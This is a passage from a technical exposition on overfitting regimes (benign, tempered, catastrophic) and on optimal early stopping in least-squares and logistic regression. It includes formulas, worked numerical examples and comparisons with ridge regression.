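Nikolaou calls this storing noise without expressing it. The study's nearly optimal lookup learner stored every noisy label, but its predictions for new inputs carried only 0.007 bits of information about those labels. For the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the same amount, the figure approaches 0.595 bits, the full uncertainty of a label.

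### Ten large directions and a flat tail

Take $n = 1{,}000$ examples, 10 large eigenvalues and a tail of $M$ equal small ones. The noise then costs roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{10}{n} + \frac{n}{M}\right).$$

The model fits every noisy target exactly with either $M = 10^4$ or $M = 10^6$ small directions, but the added error is $0.11\sigma^2$ in the first case and $0.011\sigma^2$ in the second. Increasing $M$ a hundredfold reduces this error only tenfold because the ten large directions contribute $0.01\sigma^2$ regardless of $M$.

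A more precise formula removes the unknown constants. Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, take it from earlier work on random matrices. Let $\kappa$ be the number that solves $\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa) = n$, and let $d_2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2/(\lambda_i+\kappa)^2$. The cost of the noise is then approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d_2}{n - d_2}.$$

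If the ten large eigenvalues are far above $\kappa$, each adds about 1 to the first sum, which leaves 990 for the tail, or $990/M$ per direction. This gives $d_2 = 10 + 990^2/M$.

| Small directions, $M$ | Rough cost | More precise cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | $0.92\sigma^2$ | $9.1\sigma^2$ |
| 2,000 | $0.51\sigma^2$ | $1.00\sigma^2$ |
| 10,000 | $0.11\sigma^2$ | $0.121\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000,000 | $0.011\sigma^2$ | $0.0111\sigma^2$ |

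For the thermometers, whose floor is 4, the last two rows correspond to risks of 4.48 and 4.04. With 2,000 small directions, the risk is 8, the same as for the model that copies the nearest reading. With 1,100, it is about 40, because there are barely more directions than examples and the model needs very large weights to fit the noise. The rough formula is inaccurate in that case because it requires $M$ to be much larger than $n$.

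A long tail can also distort the signal. It acts like a ridge penalty of size $\tilde\lambda$, the total tail variance divided by $n$, and shrinks the weights in the large directions. Suppose the large eigenvalues are 1 and each tail eigenvalue is 0.001. With $M = 10^4$, the model recovers about 99% of each large coefficient on average. With $M = 10^6$, the total tail variance is 1,000 and the model recovers only half, which adds far more error than the noise does if the signal is strong. Adding small directions therefore helps only while their combined variance stays small compared with $n$.

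### Spectra that make an exact fit harmless

Overfitting is benign if the excess risk of an interpolating model goes to zero as the amount of data grows. For linear regression with the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, Bartlett and colleagues showed that $D/n$ must go to zero for overfitting to be benign, and that this is sufficient if the total variance divided by $n$ also goes to zero. The tail eigenvalues must be numerous and similar, but their sum must stay small.

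These demands conflict when the spectrum is fixed and infinite. Among spectra of the form $i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$, only those with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$ are benign, so the eigenvalues must decay just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The demands are much easier to meet in high but finite dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues took a rapidly decaying spectrum and added the same small variance in every direction. Overfitting is then benign if the number of directions grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance is small compared with $n$, though not exponentially small. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives conditions for solutions that minimise other norms, again with a low-dimensional block of inputs for the signal and a high-dimensional one for the noise.

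A nearly correct covariance matrix may still give the wrong value for the error that noise adds. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues constructed two sequences of matrices whose difference becomes negligible relative to their size, yet this error goes to zero for one sequence and to about $0.17\sigma^2$ for the other. Changing $k$ directions by any amount changes $d_2/n$ by at most $3k/n$, so adding a few strong features has little effect. The eigenvalues near $\kappa$ have the most influence, and a summary of the leading components leaves them out.

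### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Fitting noisy data exactly harms many models without making them useless. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning procedures by the limit of their risk as the number of examples grows. For kernel regression without a ridge penalty, which is equivalent to minimum-norm linear regression on the kernel's features, the paper shows how this limit depends on the kernel's eigenvalue spectrum.

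| Class | Excess risk as data grow | Eigenvalues | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Goes to zero | $1/(i \log^{\alpha} i)$, $\alpha > 1$ | No familiar one |
| Tempered | Goes to a positive constant, $(\alpha - 1)\sigma^2$ | $i^{-\alpha}$, $\alpha > 1$ | Laplace |
| Catastrophic | Goes to infinity | $i^{-\log i}$ or faster | Gaussian |

In classification, catastrophic overfitting means that the error approaches chance level, since an error rate cannot go to infinity. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes all of these kernels benign, but the model then no longer fits the training data exactly.

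For data in $d$ dimensions, the Laplace kernel has $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$, so its predicted excess risk is $\sigma^2/d$. The same holds for the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks. The derivation treats the kernel's features as if they were Gaussian, which can distort the constant. In one dimension, for example, the Laplace kernel's fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points. The excess risk of straight-line interpolation, averaged over positions between two points, is $\tfrac{2}{3}\sigma^2$. The formula predicts the right class of overfitting, but its value of $\sigma^2$ is 50% too high.

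The Gaussian kernel's overfitting is classed as catastrophic, yet Belkin, Ma and Mandal obtained good results with it. The number of dimensions probably explains most of the difference. In $d$ dimensions, the kernel's eigenvalues fall roughly like $e^{-i^{2/d}}$. Leaving constants aside, they shrink over the first 10,000 by a factor of $e^{9999}$ in two dimensions, but only about 1.6 in fifty. At realistic sample sizes, the fifty-dimensional spectrum is almost flat, and a flat spectrum spreads noise thinly. In Mallinar and colleagues' simulations, more dimensions delayed the point at which the error began to diverge. Noise also does less harm in classification, where a disturbed prediction matters only if its sign changes.

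When the dimension stays fixed, smoothness alone doesn't make interpolation benign. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues proved this in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) for a broad range of smooth functions that fit noisy data exactly with close to the smallest possible norm. Such a function can't change abruptly, so when it passes through a badly wrong target, it is also wrong in a small region around that point. More data make each region smaller but also create more of them, and together they always cover a constant share of the space. The paper also cites an earlier result on two-layer networks trained on a constant target with some labels flipped. With $n$ training examples, overfitting there is benign when the dimension exceeds roughly $n^2 \log n$ (for 1,000 examples, $n^2$ alone is a million) and tempered in one dimension.

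### Deep networks trained to interpolation

Mallinar and colleagues also trained networks to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles, with different shares of the training labels flipped. The networks fitted the training labels exactly, and their error on clean test labels levelled off above zero as the training set grew. On several tasks this error was roughly equal to the share of flipped labels, as it is for the copying model. A large network can therefore be no better than a nearest-neighbour rule at limiting the effect of label noise, even though it recognises clean images far better.

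When the researchers stopped the same kind of network at the best moment, by contrast, its clean error on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 approached zero as the amount of data grew, even at considerable noise levels. In another experiment, a small network had to learn that the answer was always 1 from targets with noise of variance 1. Its test error came close to the Bayes risk early in training. Once its training error dropped below the Bayes risk, its test error rose for the rest of the run and ended at a finite level above the Bayes risk.

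These experiments used data sets of at most moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues left open whether interpolating networks could overfit benignly on other tasks. Theory has not settled the question. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on the risk of interpolating deep networks when an adversary corrupts a constant share of the targets. The bound levels off above zero, which is consistent with tempered overfitting, but the true risk could fall further.

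### Parameters in proportion to examples

If a linear model has a flat spectrum with $r$ directions per example, the more precise formula gives $\sigma^2/(r-1)$ for the test error added by fitting the noise. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this added error if the model grows in proportion. With ten directions per example, it is $0.11\sigma^2$ for both a thousand examples and a billion.

Wen and colleagues proved a similar result for classification. They took two classes with Gaussian inputs, flipped a fixed share $\rho$ of the labels and trained a linear classifier with $r$ weights per example until it interpolated. Its excess risk stays above a positive constant however large the sample is, while the clean error of some earlier iterate goes to zero as the sample grows. With clean labels, the interpolating classifier also approaches zero error, so the excess risk comes from the combination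 of label noise and mild overparametrisation. However, the constant shrinks exponentially in $r/\rho$, so the theorem doesn't show that the loss is noticeable when there are many weights per example or few wrong labels.

Wen and colleagues suggest that this explains the late decline in their ImageNet run, where the network had only about ten parameters per image. When they widened their CIFAR-10 networks with a fifth of the labels flipped, final accuracy rose most steeply with width among the narrow networks, but the best accuracy during training was nearly the same at every width. Extra width reduced the potential gain from early stopping without improving the best model. It's unclear how far the linear theory's use of parameter counts applies to deep networks, because a weight in a deep network does not correspond to one direction in the data.

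### Better iterates before a benign endpoint

The three classes describe the end of training in the limit of unlimited data, so they don't show whether an earlier iterate would have been better for a given sample. In the example with $M = 10^4$, fitting the noise adds $0.121\sigma^2$ to the finished model's risk. If the large eigenvalues are far above the others, GD can fit those ten directions while it has learned almost nothing in the tail, and the noise it has fitted by then adds only about $0.01\sigma^2$. Stopping there would lower the total risk from $1.12\sigma^2$ to about $1.01\sigma^2$, provided that the tail contains no useful signal. With $M = 10^6$, the possible reduction is only about $0.001\sigma^2$. The stopping time would therefore make much difference only for the first model, even though both could belong to a benign sequence.

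Zhang and colleagues also found that the potential gain from early stopping differed between data sets. On ImageNet with the original labels and no regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and ended at 59.8%. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.6% and ended at 67.2%. These differences slightly overstate what early stopping can achieve, because they used the test set to pick the peak. On CIFAR-10, they saw no potential gain from stopping early, and some deep networks do better at the end of training than at any earlier point.

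## Where to stop in least-squares regression

In linear regression with squared loss, a short calculation gives the stopping time that minimises excess risk. It also shows how this time depends on the data and why a single stopping time is usually a compromise.

### Signal and noise in one direction

The $n$ training examples have targets $y = x^\top w^* + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The algebra is simplest if the test set reuses the training inputs with fresh noise in their targets. The problem then separates along the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix $X^\top X/n$, whose eigenvalues are $\lambda_i$.

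Gradient flow is GD with infinitely small steps. Its time $t$ corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the exact solution when training starts from zero and minimises half the mean squared error:

$$w_i(t) = \bigl(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}\bigr)\,\hat w_i.$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is the weight at the end of training, and the factor in front of it is the spectral filter. By time 4.6, gradient flow has brought the weight to 99% of its final value in a direction with eigenvalue 1, but to only 4.5% in one with eigenvalue 0.01. For gradient descent with step size $\gamma$, the filter after $k$ steps is $1-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)^k$, which is nearly the same as the gradient flow filter at time $\gamma k$ when $\gamma\lambda_i$ is small.

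The final weight $\hat w_i$ equals the true weight plus an error of variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$ that comes from the noise. Multiplying squared errors in the weight by $\lambda_i$ turns them into prediction errors. Dropping the index and writing $w$ for the true weight, the expected excess risk from one direction is therefore

$$\underbrace{\lambda w^2 e^{-2\lambda t}}_{\text{remaining signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1-e^{-\lambda t}\bigr)^2}_{\text{fitted noise}}.$$

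The first term falls with time and the second rises. To find the minimum, write $s = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ for the fitted fraction and set the derivative of $\lambda w^2(1-s)^2 + \sigma^2 s^2/n$ to zero. This gives

$$s^* = \frac{n\lambda w^2}{n\lambda w^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{n\lambda w^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio $n\lambda w^2/\sigma^2$ is the strength of the signal in this direction relative to the noise. If the two are equal, training should stop halfway to the least-squares solution. If the signal is a hundred times stronger, training should stop 99% of the way there.

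More noise makes the best stopping time earlier, while more data or a stronger signal makes it later. When the signal is strong, these effects are only logarithmic. With $\lambda = w = \sigma^2 = 1$, the best time is 4.6 for 100 examples and 9.2 for 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in data doubles it. When the signal is weak, the formula reduces to $t^* \approx nw^2/\sigma^2$, so doubling the noise variance halves the best time. A direction without signal has $t^* = 0$, since fitting it can only increase the error.

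Stopping slightly before the end of training always helps in this setting, as long as there is some noise. By then almost no signal is left to learn, and because the error from unlearned signal is squared, learning the rest brings almost no benefit. The fitted noise still grows in proportion to each bit of extra fit. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) proves a similar result for new inputs. With a small constant step size, some finite stopping time is better than training to the end for every spectrum, on average over signals that favour no direction. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the improvement is large enough to matter.

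The effect of stopping early also depends on the step sizes. If they shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, training can fail to ever reach the best stopping time, and stopping earlier then makes the model worse.

### One signal direction and 99 noise directions

Suppose there are 100 examples and the noise variance is 1. One direction has $\lambda = 1$ and $w = 1$. The other 99 have $\lambda = 0.01$ and no signal. The formula gives $\ln 101$, or about 4.6, as the best stopping time for the signal direction. The table below shows the excess risk at several times, measured at the training inputs with fresh noise.

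| Time | Remaining signal | Fitted noise, signal direction | Fitted noise, other 99 | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1353 | 0.0040 | 0.0001 | 0.139 |
| 3.7 | 0.0006 | 0.0095 | 0.0013 | 0.0114 |
| 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0020 | 0.0119 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0325 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.3956 | 0.41 |
| End of training | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.9900 | 1.00 |

At the end of training, the model reproduces every noisy target. Its total risk is 2, twice the Bayes risk, as for the model that copies the nearest thermometer reading. Stopping at time 4.6 gives a total risk of 1.012. The best single stopping time is slightly earlier, about 3.7, because stopping sooner reduces the error in the 99 noise directions.

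The error curve is much steeper before the best stopping time than after it. Stopping at time 1 adds more than three times as much error as stopping at 20, although 20 is more than five times the best time. Fitting the noise raises the error substantially only after very long training, because the model learns the noise directions a hundred times more slowly than the signal direction.

With a noise variance of 4, the best stopping time for the signal direction falls to $\ln 26$, or about 3.3. Stopping then gives an excess risk of 0.043, compared with 4.00 at the end of training. Stopping at 4.6, the best time for a variance of 1, gives 0.047. Underestimating the variance by a factor of four therefore raises the excess risk by only about 10%, because the best stopping time depends logarithmically on the variance.

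### What changes at new inputs

Fitting $n$ noisy targets exactly always adds $\sigma^2$ to the error at the training inputs, so overfitting can be benign only at new inputs. When it is, there is less to gain from stopping early.

The earlier regression has $n = 1{,}000$ examples and a population covariance matrix with ten eigenvalues of 1 and $M$ tail eigenvalues of 0.001. The speed of training depends on the sample covariance matrix, where the tail appears as about 990 directions with eigenvalues near $0.001M/n$. For $M = 10^4$ these eigenvalues are about 0.01, so fitting most of the noise takes a training time of around 100, and stopping at 5 or 10 leaves nearly all of it unfitted.

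For $M = 10^6$ the eigenvalues are about 1, so GD fits noise almost as quickly as signal and no stopping time separates the two. The long tail already halves the weights in the ten large directions, and stopping early would shrink them further. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, the excess risk of GD at any stopping time is at least a constant times the error that the interpolating solution would make on noiseless targets. Early stopping can therefore reduce the error from noise, but it cannot correct the tail's distortion of the signal.

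### One stopping time for many directions

Each direction has its own best stopping time $t^*$, but the user has to choose a single time for all of them. Directions with large eigenvalues rarely make this choice difficult, because training them past $t^*$ adds little error. In the example with one signal direction, full training raises the error in that direction only from 0.0099 to 0.0100.

The conflict arises when some directions with similar small eigenvalues carry signal and others do not. Suppose that 33 of the 99 small directions also have a true weight of 1, and that the noise variance is 1. The best stopping time is $100\ln 2$, or about 69, for those 33 directions and 0 for the other 66, but GD learns all of them at the same speed. The best compromise is a time of about 29, which gives an excess risk of 0.26. Stopping each direction at its own best time would reduce this to 0.17.

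Sonthalia and colleagues derive the corresponding lower bound for new inputs by minimising the risk in each direction separately. No single stopping time can give a risk below this bound, and usually none reaches it. With more weights than examples, the bound also includes the signal in directions that the training inputs do not span, because gradient descent started at zero never moves the weights in those directions.

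There is no known closed formula for the best single time. As an approximation, Sonthalia and colleagues put the average nonzero eigenvalue $\bar\lambda$ and the average squared weight $\overline{w^2}$ into the formula for one direction:

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\bar\lambda}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{n\bar\lambda\,\overline{w^2}}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the step size varies, training stops when the sum of the steps reaches this value. The researchers tested the estimate on the pixels of 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with six step-size schedules. On MNIST, the estimated stopping times were generally close to the best ones, and where they differed more, the risks at the two times were still very similar. The CIFAR-10 results followed the same pattern.

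However, these tests used artificial targets whose true weights were drawn independently with equal variance in every direction, as the estimate assumes. The estimate can fail badly when the signal lies mainly in directions with large eigenvalues. In the example with one signal direction, the average eigenvalue is 0.0199 and the average squared weight is 0.01, which gives a stopping time of about 1. The excess risk at that time is 0.14, twelve times the lowest value. The averages don't reflect that the only direction with any signal is also the one that GD learns fastest.

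### Sample size and dimension

Shen, Gao and Ma (2022), in *On Optimal Early Stopping*, bound the best time for a model with $d$ independent Gaussian features of equal variance, when the targets depend on only a few combinations of them. Their bounds agree to within a constant factor, except when $n$ and $d$ are close. The formula for one direction explains the result. With far more features than examples, the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix are all near $d/n$. If the signal has total squared weight $\|\theta\|^2$, each direction holds about $\|\theta\|^2/d$ of it, so

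$$t^* \approx \frac{n}{d}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With far more examples than features, the eigenvalues are near 1 and the best stopping time is about $\ln(1 + n\|\theta\|^2/(d\sigma^2))$. Both in this case and when features far outnumber examples, the best stopping time rises with the number of examples and falls with the number of features. For 1,000 examples and a signal as strong as the noise, it is about 0.07 with 10,000 features and 0.007 with 100,000.

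The largest eigenvalue also grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so GD needs smaller steps to remain stable. If the step size shrinks accordingly, the best number of steps hardly changes, so the figures above don't mean that the larger model needs a tenth as many steps. Anyone comparing stopping times between models of different widths therefore needs to state how the step size varied.

Shen and colleagues find that the effect of dimension reverses when the model has too few features to express the signal, and the best stopping time gets later with each added feature. The signal in the missing features acts as extra noise, and adding a feature turns some of that noise into learnable signal. In their experiments, wider networks trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with 20% label noise reached their best test error sooner, which matches the case where the model has surplus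 features.

### Error rates at the best time

How quickly the excess risk at the best time falls with more data depends on the spectrum and on where the signal lies. A common assumption is that the eigenvalues decay as $\lambda_i = i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$ and that

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^{1-2r} w_i^2 \le 1.$$

A larger $r$ puts more of the signal in the large directions, which for many kernels means a smoother target function. The best time then follows from a rough calculation:

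1. By time $t$, GD has fitted most of the directions with eigenvalues above $1/t$. There are about $t^{1/a}$ of them, and each adds $\sigma^2/n$ of noise.
2. The remaining signal is at most a constant times $t^{-2r}$.
3. The two errors are equal when $t = (n/\sigma^2)^{a/(1+2ar)}$, and both are then about $(\sigma^2/n)^{2ar/(1+2ar)}$.

Wu and colleagues prove this rate for new inputs with $\sigma^2 = 1$. The rate is minimax optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for all problems that satisfy the assumption.

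Early proofs gave slower rates. The stopping rule of Yao and colleagues balances a bound on how far gradient descent on the whole population would still be from the target against a bound on how far the actual run is from that population run. The rule gives a stopping time of $n^{1/(2r+2)}$ and a squared error of order $n^{-r/(r+1)}$, which Yao and colleagues describe as suboptimal.

In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti and colleagues obtained the optimal rate for several classes of kernel by taking the eigenvalues into account. One example is the class of functions on $[0, 1]$ whose squared slope has a finite integral, for which $a = 2$ and $r = 1/2$. The squared error at their stopping time is of order $(\sigma^2/n)^{2/3}$. With a million examples and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.0001 up to a constant, compared with 0.01 from the earlier bound. The algorithm is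 the same, but because the earlier bound is loose, the rule derived from it stops far too soon, at a time of order 100 instead of the optimal 10,000.

If the kernel has only $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, the rate is $\sigma^2 m/n$. Fitting all $m$ directions completely gives an error of the same order, so early stopping helps little unless the signal is weak or $m$ is close to $n$.

Raskutti and colleagues also show that, after the best stopping time, the expected error for eigenvalues of the form $i^{-a}$ is at least $\sigma^2 t^{1/a}/(4n)$, until this bound reaches a fixed ceiling. With $a = 2$, training four times as long doubles the bound. The bound grows more slowly when the eigenvalues decay faster, because each doubling of the training time adds fewer new directions to the fit. In a simulation with 100 evenly spaced points, a V-shaped target function and noise of variance 1, the error reached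 its minimum by about 20 steps of size 0.25 and then began to rise.

### The stopping time as a ridge penalty

Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty $\mu\|w\|^2$. Like early stopping, it shrinks the directions with small eigenvalues most, but its filter is $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ instead of $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. Ali and colleagues match the two methods by setting $\mu = 1/t$. Both filters are then close to $\lambda t$ for very small eigenvalues and close to 1 for very large ones.

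The comparison rests on two inequalities, with $x = \lambda t$:

$$e^{-x} \le \frac{1}{1+x}, \qquad 1 - e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

Gradient flow stopped at time $t$ never leaves more signal unlearned than ridge regression with penalty $1/t$, and its filter is at most 1.2985 times as large. Since the error from fitted noise depends on the square of the filter, that error is at most 1.6862 times as large. At the training inputs, the excess risk of gradient flow is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, at every time and for every signal and spectrum. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove this bound only on average over signals with no preferred direction.

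Gradient flow is also exactly equivalent to a ridge regression with a different penalty in each direction:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{e^{\lambda_i t}-1}.$$

The equivalent ridge penalty on direction $i$ is close to $1/t$ when $\lambda_i t$ is small and almost zero when it is large. In the example with one signal direction, stopping at time 4.6 amounts to a penalty of 0.21 on each of the 99 noise directions and 0.01 on the signal, whereas ordinary ridge regression has to use the same penalty for both.

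*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the link between time and penalty for any smooth convex loss. When GD starts from zero with a suitably small constant step size, its training loss at time $t$ plus $\|w\|^2/(4t)$ lies between the lowest penalised loss with penalty $1/(4t)$ and the lowest with penalty $1/t$. The result needs no assumptions about how the data arose, but it is coarser than the comparison for least squares. It limits the training loss and the size of the weights, so a bound on population risk requires a further argument.

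One run of gradient descent passes through every stopping time. For kernel regression, Raskutti and colleagues estimate that each step takes order $n^2$ operations, whereas solving a ridge problem takes order $n^3$ for each new penalty. One full eigendecomposition would give the ridge solution for all penalties, but it also takes order $n^3$ operations.

### When stopping beats a tuned penalty

The constant of 1.69 limits only how much worse gradient flow can be than ridge regression, and gradient flow can also be better. In the example with one signal direction, the best ridge penalty is about 0.10 and gives an excess risk of 0.0247. Gradient flow stopped at its best time reaches 0.0114, less than half as much. Ridge regression needs a fairly large penalty to keep noise out of the 99 small directions, and this penalty removes 9% of the signal, while gradient flow has lost only 2.5% by its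 best time.

Wu and colleagues show that GD's advantage over ridge regression can grow without limit as the sample grows. They first prove that, for every ridge penalty, there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of GD is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. This holds for new inputs and without assuming that the signal is spread evenly, a case Ali and colleagues had left open. The proof requires a correctly specified linear model, inputs without heavy tails, independent components after the directions are rescaled to equal variance, and a bounded signal-to-noise ratio. The constant depends on that bound and on the input distribution, and it can exceed 1.69.

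The reverse guarantee does not hold. For power-law spectra, the two methods have the same rate when $r \le 1$. For larger $r$, the excess risk of ridge regression can fall no faster than $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$ on some problems, even with the best penalty, a limit called saturation. GD's rate keeps improving as $r$ grows. Yao and colleagues had already noted that early stopping avoids saturation, but they could compare only upper bounds on the error.

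Saturation comes from how the filters treat large eigenvalues. Ridge regression leaves a fraction of about $\mu/\lambda$ of the signal unlearned, so halving that fraction requires halving the penalty, which fits more noise. For GD the fraction is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which shrinks exponentially with training time. With $a = 2$ and $r = 2$, the error rates are $n^{-0.89}$ for GD and $n^{-0.80}$ for ridge regression. If the constants are equal, ridge regression's error on a million examples is about 3.4 times that of GD. The gap between the exponents approaches its upper limit of one third when $a$ is close to 1 and $r$ is very large.

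Ridge regression can still win by a small margin. The best fitted fraction in a direction, $s^*$, can also be written as

$$s^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2/(nw^2)}.$$

If every direction has the same squared weight $w^2$, the ideal filter is exactly the ridge filter with penalty $\sigma^2/(nw^2)$. One penalty is then ideal for every direction, while gradient flow can only approximate the ideal filter. If all 100 directions in the example have a true weight of 1, tuned ridge regression has an excess risk of 0.5049, and gradient flow stopped at its best time has 0.5050.

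Ali and colleagues prove that, on average over signals with no preferred direction, the risk at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.2147 times the risk at the best ridge penalty. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.0036. A small advantage for ridge regression is compatible with the theorem of Wu and colleagues, which allows GD to be worse by a constant factor. GD beats ridge regression by a much larger margin only when the signal lies mainly in the large directions. By contrast, neither GD nor SGD is always at least as good as the other up to a constant factor.

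A large enough regularisation penalty can make early stopping unnecessary. For signals spread evenly over the directions, Sonthalia and colleagues prove that stopping early never helps once the penalty is at least $\sigma^2/(nw^2)$, the optimal value. Such a penalty already shrinks every direction by at least the ideal amount, so stopping early would only remove more signal. In their MNIST experiments, early stopping still helped with half the optimal penalty, though less than with no penalty. With one and a half times the optimal penalty, the risk fell throughout training.

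## Where to stop in classification with the logistic loss

With squared loss, gradient descent approaches a finite solution. Classifiers usually train on logistic loss, which has no finite minimiser for an overparametrised linear classifier. The classifier's predicted probabilities keep moving towards 0 and 1 as training continues, even where the labels are partly random.

### Weights that grow without limit

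A linear classifier computes a score $x^\top w$ and converts it into a probability for the label +1:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x^\top w}}.$$

With labels coded as +1 and −1, the logistic loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y\,x^\top w$ is the margin. The margin is positive if the model predicts the right label, and it grows with the model's confidence in that label. Training data are linearly separable if some $w$ gives every example a positive margin, which is almost surely true for an overparametrised linear classifier with continuous inputs.

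If $w$ separates the data, $2w$ doubles every margin and has a lower loss, so no finite $w$ minimises the loss. Gradient descent keeps lengthening $w$, while its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector whose smallest margin on the training set is as large as possible. An example with a large margin $m$ has a loss of about $e^{-m}$, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient and training keeps raising those margins. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved this convergence for small step sizes, and *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) states it for any fixed step size.

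### One label in five flipped, in log loss

For the photographs with one label in five flipped, the best prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.8. The lowest possible expected log loss is therefore $H(0.2)$, or 0.50 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

Suppose the model that copies the nearest label has one score per training photograph, and gradient flow trains these scores from zero. Each margin $m$ grows at a rate of one minus the model's confidence in the training label, so $m + e^m = t + 1$ at time $t$. A new photograph gets the score of its near-identical training neighbour, whose label is correct for the new photograph 68% of the time.

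| Training time | Confidence in the copied label | Training loss | Population log loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.68 | 0.386 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4.4 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 103 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.48 | 0.32 |
| 10,007 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.95 | 0.32 |

The error rate is the same at every time after zero, so stopping early can't improve this model's accuracy. But it can greatly reduce the log loss, which is lowest when the confidence matches the 68% success rate. Once the confidence passes about 0.83, the model has a higher log loss than one that gives every photograph a probability of 0.5. The log loss then grows slowly but without limit, by about 0.74 nats for each tenfold increase in training time.

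Overconfidence raises the log loss even when a model makes no avoidable mistakes. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a classifier that always picks the true class with a confidence of 0.99 has the lowest possible error rate, 0.20, but a log loss of 0.93.

### A stopping time with nearly optimal probabilities

Wu and colleagues study Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and labels drawn from a logistic model with true weights $w^*$:

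$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y\,x^\top w^*}}.$$

Labels are close to coin tosses near the boundary between the classes and more reliable further away, unlike labels flipped at a constant rate. The true score $x^\top w^*$ has bounded variance, so the noise doesn't disappear as the data grow. If that variance is 1, even the best classifier is wrong about a third of the time. The inputs vary in at least $n$ directions, which makes the training set separable despite the noise.

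The analysis compares GD with an arbitrary fixed weight vector $u$, the comparator. For a smooth convex loss and a small enough step size $\gamma$, every step $t$ satisfies

$$\hat R(w_t) + \frac{\|w_t-u\|^2}{2\gamma t} \;\le\; \hat R(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\gamma t}.$$

This limits the length of the stopped weights:

1. Stop at the first step where the training loss is no higher than the comparator's.
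2. One step earlier, the training loss was still above $\hat R(u)$, so the inequality forces $\|w_{t-1}-u\| \le \|u\|$.
3. The weights at that step were therefore at most twice as long as $u$, and the last step adds little.

The stopped model fits the training data at least as well as the comparator, and its weight norm is not much more than twice the comparator's. Classifiers with small weight norm can't fit arbitrary labels with large margins, so capacity bounds are informative here, although they fail for interpolating networks.

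Wu and colleagues choose as comparator the part of $w^*$ in the $k$ directions that contribute most to the variance of the true score. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the excess log loss of the stopped model is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*_{1:k}\|^2\}}{n}} \;+\; \text{variance of the score in the omitted directions}.$$

If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both terms go to zero for every problem in the setting, even if $w^*$ has infinite length. When $w^*$ has finite length, it can itself be the comparator, which gives a faster rate. For example, with eigenvalues $i^{-2}$ and score variances $i^{-4}$, the bound improves from about $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-2/3}$. Neither bound describes the exact trade-off between unlearned signal and fitted noise, which is known much more precisely for linear regression.

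This is an oracle stopping time, because it depends on the training loss of unknown weights. If the comparator is the true weights $w^*$, that loss is close to the log-loss floor when there are many examples, so training should stop at about that level. For 1,000 photographs with one label in five flipped, the floor is 0.50, and the training log loss of the ideal predictor falls within 0.035 of it in about 95% of samples.

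A small excess log loss also guarantees good probabilities and good accuracy. Let $C(w)$ be the mean squared difference between the predicted and the true probabilities. Then

$$\text{excess error rate} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C(w)} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess log loss}}.$$

An excess log loss of 0.02 ensures that $C(w)$ is at most 0.01 and the excess error rate at most 0.2. A low excess error rate doesn't ensure a low excess log loss, since a model can classify perfectly and still be badly overconfident.

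Wu and colleagues also ran GD on 1,000 examples with 2,000 features, eigenvalues $i^{-2}$ and signal in the first 100 directions. Both the excess log loss and the excess error rate were small at a suitable stopping time and rose as GD approached interpolation.

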